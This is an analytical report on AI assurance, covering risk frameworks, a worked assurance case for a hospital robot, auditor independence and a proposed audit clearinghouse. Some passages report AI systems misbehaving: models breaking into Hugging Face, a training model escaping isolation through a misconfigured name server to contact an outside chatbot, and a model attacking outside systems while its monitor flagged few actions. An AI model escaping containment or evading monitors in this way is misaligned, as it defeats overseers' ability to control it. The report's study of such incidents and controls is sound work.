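|---|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | The problem, the proposed system, its likely effects and misuse | A schedule of work; a description of the system; testable requirements | Which harms count, and when the list is long enough |
| Characterise and prioritise risks | The needs, design details and expert opinion | Rough estimates of how severe and how likely each risk is | The estimates, and which risks to set aside |
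| Evaluate risks | The priority risks; tests of the model, the whole system and its users | A completed risk assessment | How much testing is enough |
| Manage risks | The assessment and possible controls | Controls, an updated assessment and the six protocols | How much remaining risk to accept |

In the first step, the robot's team counted annoyances, such as wasting people's time, as assurance needs alongside injuries, because the robot needs patients and clinicians to accept it.

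In the second step, the team set many risks aside as unimportant and focused on patient mix-ups and the robot getting lost. A mix-up could lead to the wrong treatment. Getting lost would usually cause only a delay, but the team expected it to happen often. Ranking a severe hazard against a frequent one requires judging how many delays are as bad as one wrong treatment, and the process does not supply that judgment.

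Tests supported these estimates, so the team redesigned the robot. The new components could fail in new ways, so the team repeated the process, and this second round produced the list of 58 risks. After tests offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, the team concluded that the risks were adequately controlled. The paper gives no failure rate for either hazard and no threshold for "adequately". This evidence may be enough for a prototype demonstration, but without those figures another hospital could not check the conclusion or apply the same standard to a rival robot.

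The team also wrote protocols for later stages of the robot's use but did not use them. Under one protocol, staff would review each change to the robot, run automatic tests and, if necessary, evaluate the robot further before installing the change. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about whether this process would catch a harmful update.

### The defence department's version

The framework by Kapusta and colleagues has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Its lead author also worked on the MITRE paper. To see how the framework differs, suppose a military hospital wants the same robot.

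Preparation starts from the hospital's need, the proposed robot and its documentation. Developers record where and how the robot will work, including how people might misuse it. The top-level claim is the same for every system: it will do its job without unacceptable risks. Developers break this claim into sub-claims and decide what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will accept or reject it. This phase produces the system's documentation, a set of claims and an assurance plan.

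In the second phase, developers assess the robot, fix the problems they find and check that the fixes worked. They repeat this until the responsible people have reviewed and accepted the assurance case. The phase ends with an assured system, an approved plan and the cases that support it. In the maintenance phase, which lasts as long as the robot is in use, staff monitor the robot, control its software versions and deal with incidents. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever they discover an unforeseen risk.

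This sequence has two advantages. A hospital that sets its evidence requirements before the results arrive will find it harder to lower them afterwards. A single argument can also expose problems that separate reviews miss. For example, a security team might check the robot's software for known vulnerabilities while a safety board checks its motors, and neither might ask whether a printed pattern taped to a door could steer the robot into the wrong room.

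But Kapusta and colleagues leave the criteria, methods and division of roles to developers and their organisations. They call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. Two hospitals could therefore examine the same robot and evidence, and only one would consider the robot assured. The flexibility is deliberate, because a medical device and a drone fall under different standards, and organisations may reasonably tolerate different risks. It also lets a developer follow every step while setting a very low threshold for "sufficient" confidence. Kapusta and colleagues expect clearer requirements to speed up deployment, but they report no trial and acknowledge that practical use will require more detail.

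### A small assurance case

The following case for the robot uses invented figures. A ward wants the robot to measure adult patients' vital signs day and night. The robot relies on its camera both to recognise patients and to take readings.

- Top claim: on this ward, fewer than one in 1,000 of the entries that version 1 of the robot makes in medical records will be seriously wrong.
- Sub-claim A: fewer than one in 2,000 entries will belong to a different patient. Evidence: 6,000 supervised rounds without a mix-up, and a design analysis showing that a mix-up requires several separate failures.
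- Sub-claim B: fewer than one in 2,000 entries will misstate the right patient's vital signs badly enough to affect treatment. Evidence: a nurse took the same measurements on all 6,000 rounds and found no serious difference.
- Unresolved doubt: all 6,000 rounds took place in daylight, and the camera may do worse on a dark ward.

An entry can be wrong because it belongs to someone else or because it misstates the values. If each kind of error affects fewer than one entry in 2,000, the two together affect fewer than one in 1,000, so the top claim follows from the sub-claims. By the 3/p rule, 6,000 rounds without an error are enough to support each sub-claim with 95% confidence.

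The doubt about night rounds weakens both sub-claims, and more daytime rounds would not reduce it. The ward could test the robot at night, fit it with a lamp, or limit the claim to daytime and have nurses do the night rounds. With the last option, nobody has to estimate how likely the camera is to fail in the dark. Much of the practical value of an assurance case comes from turning a vague worry into a restriction like this.

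### Why the doubts do not add up to one number

If the ward has too few nurses for the night rounds, it may not be able to restrict the robot to daytime use, and someone has to judge how much confidence in the original claim remains. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the robot works as well at night as by day, and would be 90% sure of the original claim if it does. Her overall confidence should be at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. It could be as high as 92%, because the robot might do somewhat worse at night and still meet the target. She cannot use the daytime evidence to decide where in that range her confidence should be.

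The 90% is questionable because the case mixes two kinds of number. The 95% from the 3/p rule is the chance that the test would have caught a robot at the limit of one error in 2,000, while the reviewer's 80% is a degree of belief. To turn the 95% into a degree of belief, she has to assume how good the robot was likely to be before anyone tested it, and a colleague with a different assumption would get a different answer from the same 6,000 rounds.

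The problem is more serious in larger cases, where small doubts about many sub-claims can add up. Suppose the MITRE team had written one sub-claim for each of its 58 risks and was 95% confident in each. If the doubts were independent, the team's confidence that all 58 sub-claims were true would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. If every doubt came from the same source, such as a simulator that might be inaccurate, it would still be 95%. The team could not tell which figure was closer to the truth from evidence about each risk separately. To be at least 90% confident in all 58 sub-claims however the doubts were related, it would need about 99.8% confidence in each.

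There is also no sub-claim for a risk that nobody listed. Confidence that a list is complete usually comes from long experience with similar systems, and a new kind of AI system has no such history.

Researchers have proposed many formulas for combining doubts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and found that proposals usually included an example with a sensible result. They showed that the formulas could also produce implausible results, and they found little evidence that working engineers could rely on any of them. To choose between formulas, researchers would need many assurance cases with a stated level of confidence and a record of how the systems later performed. No such collection exists for AI, so reviewers have no tested way to produce a single figure.

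### A trial of a complete method

Kim and colleagues have gone further than most by building a method that an outside assessor can follow from beginning to end and trying it on real systems. Their paper, which dates from January 2026, describes four parts:

- a responsibility matrix, which sets out how far each group, from leaders and developers to end users and affected communities, should be involved at each stage of a project;
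- an interview protocol, with questions for each group;
- a maturity matrix, which rates each aspect of the project as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate ratings for the process and its results;
- a report template, which includes recommendations and an overall grade from 1 to 4.

A grade of 1 means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. A system gets 2 if it falls below baseline expectations, 3 if it meets them without evidence of best practice, and 4 if it follows best practice. These grades describe how well an organisation has worked, but they do not settle whether to deploy the system. The matrix also weights its categories equally in every use, whereas MITRE's assessors focus on the worst risks. For the robot, an assessor would still have to decide how much a poor rating for patient identification should matter.

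The researchers applied the method to two tools. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and there they interviewed seven people. They found problems that no accuracy test would have revealed. The firm had pushed ahead with the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that model, and some interviewees struggled to answer questions about decisions made long before.

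Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the method and discussed it. Most thought it was sound and easy to learn. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements about the same system, and one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

Interviews with six experts can support very little. Even if the six had been a random sample and had all approved, the share of experts who approve could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. Six interviews would also have about a 26% chance of missing an objection held by one expert in five. The researchers found these six through contacts and referrals, and the six judged the method from a presentation, without having used it.

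Only one of the two applications, the housing tool, came close to a fresh test. The firm had already decommissioned the tagging tool, and the researchers had used it to develop the maturity matrix. They collected no data on either system's performance, so the ratings of results remain largely untested. They also made no comparisons, so nobody can tell whether a competent consultant would have found the same problems without the method, or whether a second assessor would have given the same grades. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, provided part of the funding. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years. They have shown that outsiders can carry out the method and learn something from it.

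### Six practical gaps

MITRE's complaint that there is no standard for matching effort to consequence still holds. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI and the AI testing company Resaro, gives the example of a medical transcription system, which must make fewer errors than one that takes meeting notes. Deciding how many fewer is difficult. If the ward tightened its limit on wrong entries from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, it would need 60,000 rounds without an error instead of 6,000. Someone has to decide which harms justify ten times the work. Military safety engineers have tables that combine severity with likelihood, but Kapusta and colleagues note that much of the existing literature does not address risks without direct physical harm, such as an unfair allocation of housing.

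MITRE's summit brief listed how to describe the operational domain among its open questions. For the robot, room numbers and patients' ages are easy to write down, but blankets, visitors, half-drawn curtains and patients asleep on their sides may also affect a camera, and the list has no obvious end. The description also has to be usable. For example, a rule against operating in poor light works only if the robot measures the light or the staff know what counts as poor.

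Software updates can arrive faster than the ward can test them. If the robot makes 50 rounds a day, 6,000 rounds take 120 days, so a vendor that updates the software every month would always replace a version before it had completed them. The ward needs a way to argue that some of the evidence from earlier versions still applies, which is especially hard when the model has been retrained. Both MITRE and the defence department ask for reassessment after significant changes, but neither has a general test for which changes are significant. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, considers it infeasible in most cases to assure systems that keep learning in service, because someone would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe.

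Organisations also struggle to reuse each other's work. Ward and colleagues found many frameworks but no standard approach, and vocabulary differs even within one organisation. For example, safety engineers write about hazards and mishaps, while security specialists write about threats and exploits. Partnership on AI and Resaro point out that a technical team asked for "explainability" may produce a picture of which pixels influenced the model, when managers wanted reasons they could give to the person affected. MITRE's laboratory offers a template for assurance plans and a searchable library of metrics, data sets and past investigations. But no standard metric covers the problem in one MITRE pilot, which was that the designers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the field.

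The people who work with the model need assessment too, and their performance may change while the software stays the same. If one robot entry in 1,000 is seriously wrong and nurses catch nine errors in ten, one wrong entry in 10,000 gets through. After months without trouble, the nurses may catch only half the errors, and five times as many will get through. Adelard expects that human operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge, which is demanding for someone who also has other work. Practitioners at a workshop described in *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) named teamwork between people and autonomous systems as a critical gap, along with explainability and data management. The paper also argues that some principles for assuring human organisations apply to AI more directly than those for software.

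At ten minutes of a nurse's time each, the 6,000 comparison readings would take 1,000 hours. A large hospital might be able to afford that, but a small clinic could not. Partnership on AI and Resaro warn of a two-tier system in which the organisations least able to absorb a failure are also the least able to test for one. If fifty hospitals shared the work, each would need only 20 hours, provided their wards were similar enough for the evidence to apply to all of them. A speaker at MITRE's summit expected the greatest return on investment to come from automating assurance tools. Automation could cut the cost of rerunning tests and filling in documents, but someone would still have to collect reference measurements from real patients.

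### What OpenAI and the nuclear regulator have begun

In September 2026, two months after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed that frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, should not continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

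OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release.

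OpenAI's argument that a model is safe changes between research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When employees start to use a model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so isolation offers less protection. Before allowing this use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions. Before public release, it runs more tests, including outside testing for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. These alerts provide evidence from the same model doing real work, which most AI assurance lacks.

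An incident at OpenAI on 20 September tested the kinds of claims such an argument makes. A model in training got past its isolation through a misconfigured name server and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. The incident refuted a claim that the model could not reach the internet, supported a claim that monitoring would detect it if it did, and counted against any claim that staff would stop it quickly. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. A job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Those 35 seconds begin only after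 detection, so the total time from escape to halt still depends mainly on the monitors.

OpenAI makes the final decision. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The framework assigns these roles, but people inside the company still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

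The British nuclear industry has decades of experience with safety cases, and Adelard, in a study for the industry's regulator, starts by asking where AI could be used at all. It recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component, and looks for uses in which a plant can tolerate or compensate for the component's unreliability. Software that predicts when a pump needs maintenance might qualify if engineers inspect the pump anyway. Another goal of the project is to develop ways of assessing confidence in AI systems, so even specialists in safety cases regard that work as unfinished. A nuclear regulator can refuse a use that it cannot assess, but OpenAI has a harder task because its customers choose the uses.

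### The problem of confirmation bias

Whoever writes an assurance case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough and has to find support for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the writer usually works for the developer. Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the experiment with 27 versions of a program, has long objected that starting from the conclusion invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

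The loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006 is a well-known example of the objection. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and that their safety case had missed the key dangers.

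Defenders of assurance cases can reply that the bias lies in people and their incentives, whatever kind of document they write. A developer who publishes only test scores can also pick the flattering ones. But a written case gives critics a specific argument to examine, which scores alone do not. It can also include doubts and contrary evidence, as the robot's case does with the night rounds. An organisation can also set its requirements before the results come in, and pay someone else to try to find flaws in the argument.

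This reply is convincing about the errors that appear in a case, but less so about omissions. The robot's case limits how many entries will be wrong but not how many will be missing. This is a serious omission because the MITRE team expected the robot to get lost often, and a patient whose condition worsens while it is lost could come to harm. The gap would remain even if every figure in the case were correct. A reviewer would find it by setting the argument aside and asking how a patient could get hurt, which is easier for someone who does not need a reassuring answer.

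## Who is qualified and independent enough to assess AI systems?

The largest US developers have promised to bring in independent assessors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies run controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

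In December the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model ..." by the end of 2026, according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards exist. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract with an auditor on the last day of 2026. The auditor's task has also changed since the September accord, which called for assessing a company's controls. Monitoring model safety could mean monitoring the models themselves, which takes different skills and much more access.

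An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor each year from 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Cooley, 2026). The subtitle on independent verification in a draft federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that do the audits, according to DLA Piper. Dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

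### What an auditor would audit against

An Illinois auditor will check an AI developer against the developer's own published safety framework, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. The law lists topics the framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to critical incidents, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The law firm Akerman likens this to securities regulation, because the state makes companies disclose their plans and leaves the public to draw conclusions, rather than judging which models are good or bad.

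Cooley's lawyers add that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors can borrow accountants' general rules on how to plan an audit, gather evidence and document it, but these rules don't specify how often a model may misbehave before a safeguard counts as inadequate.

Suppose a developer promises that monitoring software will read the record of every hacking test. An auditor picks 60 records at random and finds that the software read all of them. By the 3/p rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that it read at least 95% of all the records. This audit doesn't test whether the software notices attacks. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the model's attack on outside systems, and it would have passed such an audit.

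Checking promises is still useful. If OpenAI had promised to monitor all its tests, compliance auditors could have found that it wasn't monitoring the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But they would find nothing wrong at a company that had promised less, so compliance audits alone reward modest promises. The penalties do little to counter this, since Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, which is at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company required to hire an auditor.

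Other criteria exist, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Arrangement | What the assessor checks | Who wrote the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether the company's safety controls work | The company, for now |
| Illinois law | Whether the company follows its safety framework, and the state of its internal controls | The company, on topics the law lists |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether an organisation manages its AI work systematically | An international standards committee |
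| SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 certificate | A company's security and data controls, plus technical tests of its AI agents, repeated quarterly | The US accountants' professional body and a private certification scheme |

A hospital could buy a triage tool from a vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still not know how many urgent patients the tool would miss. The certificate covers the vendor's management, and a well-managed vendor can make a poor tool. The combination in the last row is new and comes closer to testing a product, but it covers agents that businesses use, not the catastrophic risks that the Illinois law addresses.

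The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights advocacy group, doubts that better drafting alone would solve this. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that assessing AI effectively is an open technical challenge and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. An AI auditor therefore has to make choices that are already settled for a financial auditor.

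A law can also define auditors' job so narrowly that good auditors make no difference. In 2021, New York City required audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It also warns that a badly designed system of assessment might protect AI companies more than it protects the people their products affect. A company can show a clean audit report to a court or a journalist even if the auditors didn't examine the harm in question.

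### Skills, access and credentials

Few people are ready to do this work. In *Ecosystem Requirements*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA, which advises the president on technology policy, called a supply of qualified auditors the "linchpin" of robust evaluation and recommended more investment in training. For its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. They found that every kind of audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, of regulation and ethics, and of the relevant sector. Technical roles also require a deep understanding of complex AI systems, while governance roles depend more on leadership and strategy.

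Few individuals have all the expertise an audit requires. To audit the triage tool, a firm might need a statistician to judge the test results, an emergency doctor to judge the labels, and somebody who knows medical device law. The researchers found no clear route into a career in AI assurance. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff, because outside courses are expensive and teach little that auditors can use. Smaller firms told the government they struggle to attract and keep people.

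A qualified team also needs information about the system. The roadmap lists five kinds an assessor may require: the system's requirements and limits, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and documents about its management. Some services need only the documents, while others need full access to the inner workings. Companies often refuse because they fear exposing trade secrets or creating a security risk, and some have never kept the records an assessor asks for. Companies may also hand over more than the assessor needs, since the two sides have no shared idea of what a given kind of audit requires.

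Secure enclaves may ease part of this conflict. These are protected computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to its developer. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted them. Enclaves don't help an assessor who needs to interview engineers or read internal messages about why a company ignored a warning.

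Anyone who wants to hire an assessor needs a way to identify a good one. The British government considered three options: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, or relying on accreditation, in which a national body confirms that a firm is competent and impartial. It decided to start by certifying individuals.

It put off the other two, process certification and accreditation, partly because assurance methods are still immature. Certifying a process could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and would make a method harder to change when a better one appears. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, it took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. AI developers can release several versions of a model in that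 time. Assurance firms offer such different services that common accreditation requirements would be hard to write, and accredited firms would have few standards to apply. The national accreditation service, UKAS, was running a pilot for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers only management systems.

Starting with individuals avoids some of these problems but not the main one. An examiner can test whether a candidate understands sampling or medical device law, but not yet whether the candidate's verdicts are reliable, because the field has hardly any records of verdicts checked against outcomes. The tools that professionals would use also vary in quality. The British government cites a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

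To carry out its plan, the government promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and develop a skills framework in its first year, and map the information assessors need. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund. The roadmap is a policy paper, not a law, so after the change of government in 2026 ministers could abandon these promises without asking Parliament. The consortium was still taking shape in June 2026, according to techUK. Even if ministers keep to the original timetable, the consortium's first year can hardly end before mid-2027, a few months before the first Illinois audits are due.

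The roadmap also contains a forecast that the British assurance market could grow from £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. The market would have to grow about 30% a year for 11 years. The sector employed an estimated 12,500 people, so at the same output per person it would need about 230,000 by 2035. Automation might reduce that number, but the forecast looks optimistic for an industry that cannot fill its current vacancies. The forecast also covers sales of every kind of assurance, and independent third-party firms account for a relatively small part of the market.

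### When the company chooses and pays

Training more assessors would not necessarily make them honest. Suppose the vendor of the triage tool needs an annual audit and asks five competent firms for quotes. One has a reputation for failing products, so the vendor hires another, perhaps telling itself that the strict firm is difficult to work with. After a few years, the strict firm has lost most of its clients and its competitors have noticed why, though nobody has lied or offered a bribe. Adding more firms gives the vendor more chances to find a lenient one, especially when hospitals cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

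An assessor can also please a client without writing anything false. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, does the tests properly and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A firm that helped design the controls it is checking has a further reason not to find fault with them.

Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars pay that depends on the audit's results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer therefore cannot offer a bonus for a clean report. But it can still decide whether to hire the same firm for the next annual audit, and the prospect of repeat business may be worth more to the firm than any bonus.

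Even a non-profit assessor may have to rely on the company it is investigating for money. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and OpenAI paid for them, as Stan reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Few non-profits could pay such a bill alone, so a company that disliked an inquiry could stop it by refusing to pay. OpenAI's payment does not show that METR softened its findings.

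Audit firms themselves have asked for stricter rules. Desai, who runs the accredited AI assurance firm Schellman, points out that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. An executive at the audit firm A-LIGN made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

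Both firms would gain from rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. They may still be right, since a careful auditor does have higher costs than a careless one. Desai's remedies would also still let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Disclosure would tell readers about this conflict, but the auditor would still have a reason to keep the client happy. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, went further in a comment in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, arguing that audits deserve more confidence only where auditors have the right incentives, enough independence and enough access.

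### A trial with polluting factories

Economists have tested what happens when the client no longer chooses the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire and pay their own auditor for a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the economists ran with the state's pollution regulator.

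They took 473 factories and randomly selected 233 for a new system. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the report contained;
- technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure called a backcheck;
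- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories that kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

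Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the factories assigned to them than about those that had hired them. This suggests that the incentives caused most of the dishonesty, since the people and their skills were the same.

The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of this size would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The effect on pollution was modest compared with the large effect on reporting, which makes sense because an accurate report only helps if the regulator acts on it and the factory expects the regulator to act.

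Because factories were randomly assigned to the new system, the trial provides much stronger evidence than a comparison of industries with different audit rules. But each factory in the new system received all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without central payment or backchecks.

### The clearinghouse proposal

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh ask Congress to bring several of these features to AI by creating a federal body that stands between developers and auditors. They argue that safety claims about AI currently rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. "Entirely" is slightly too strong, because government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test frontier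 models and publish unwelcome results. But those bodies generally depend on developers' cooperation, and they do not audit every company every year.

An audit would go through the following steps.

1. Accreditation. An auditing firm applies to the clearinghouse, which checks it against minimum standards. Only accredited firms can receive work. This would give buyers an answer to the question the White House accord leaves open, namely who counts as an auditor.

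2. Fees. Developers that opt in pay into a common fund, and the fund pays the auditors. A developer's money would no longer go to an auditor of its choice. Garcia and Siegel Singh also want the fund to help new auditing firms enter the market, which could relieve the shortage of assessors over time.

3. Assignment. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse acts as a neutral intermediary and decides which accredited firm does it. The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a strict auditor does not lose business by being strict.

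4. Oversight. The government directly supervises the auditing firms. US financial audits provide a partial model. After a series of corporate scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which deals with standards for auditors, as described in NTIA's *Financial Assurance*. Public companies in the United States still hire and pay their own auditors, however, so on this point the clearinghouse would be stricter than the system that checks their accounts.

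At least one developer, Anthropic, has endorsed some of these ideas. It has called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so it has an interest in presenting the idea as popular. Endorsing a principle also commits a company to much less than accepting an auditor it did not choose.

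### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The evidence from Gujarat directly supports the second and third steps. Auditors there reported more honestly when someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them, and that incentive is not specific to pollution. The rest of the comparison is less favourable.

Audits were compulsory for the Gujarat factories, but developers would choose whether to join the clearinghouse. A company that expects a bad report can stay out, hire its own auditor and still honour the White House accord, so the companies that join might be the ones with the least to hide. If fees are also voluntary, a large developer can threaten to leave and take its money with it, which gives the clearinghouse the same reason to please developers that auditors have when developers hire them directly. Long commitments would weaken that threat, and a compulsory fee would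 remove it. If a state such as Illinois accepted only audits by firms that the clearinghouse had assigned, large developers there would have to join or break the law.

Voluntary inspection has worked when the members of a scheme had to pay for each other's failures. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, the origin of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. An inspector that also insures boilers loses money if it passes one that explodes. An AI auditor paid a fixed fee has no such stake. The fixed fee protects it from pressure to approve a system but doesn't reward it for looking harder.

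Neutral assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In a random draw among 40 accredited firms, each would have a one in 40 chance of getting a particular developer in any year, but with only three firms the chance would be one in three, and the same auditors and developer could expect to work together repeatedly. Matching expertise to the task shrinks the pool further, because a firm that can test whether a model helps people to make pathogens may know little about hacking. If only one accredited firm can do a certain test, the clearinghouse has to assign that firm, and the developer knows in advance which one it will be. This could remain the case for years for the most specialised tests.

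Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle to auditing AI than it was to auditing factories. An inspector who measures smoke learns little that a competitor would want, but an auditor with full access to a frontier model could leak information worth billions of dollars or useful to a hostile state. Developers will therefore object more strongly to opening their systems to a firm they did not select. The clearinghouse could address this by requiring auditors to meet security standards for accreditation and by having them do as much testing as possible in enclaves. But if it satisfied developers by restricting auditors to documents, even independent auditors would have to base their opinions on what the developer chose to write down.

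Illinois also lets developers redact trade secrets from the reports, along with anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must keep the full version for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper's lawyers found no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to see it. Outsiders will therefore struggle to check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure. A clearinghouse that received every full report could check this without publishing the secrets.

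The clearinghouse would be a federal body, so it could come under political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because they expect government agencies to become less independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases: *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies on ambiguous laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company, or punish another, could press the clearinghouse to drop a strict auditor from its list or to steer an assignment. Random assignment offers some protection, because the clearinghouse could hold the draw in public and anyone could see if it ignored the result. Accreditation decisions are easier to influence because they require more judgment.

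EO 14409, a federal executive order on frontier AI, provides for classified benchmarking and a "trusted partner" title. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the order because the title has no established criteria and the same authority sets the standards and verifies models against them, which leaves no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. The proposal would have the defence department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. MITRE, which runs such centres, would be an obvious candidate. The centres would add technical skill and staff who can handle classified information, but they depend on the government for most of their money and might be reluctant to contradict it.

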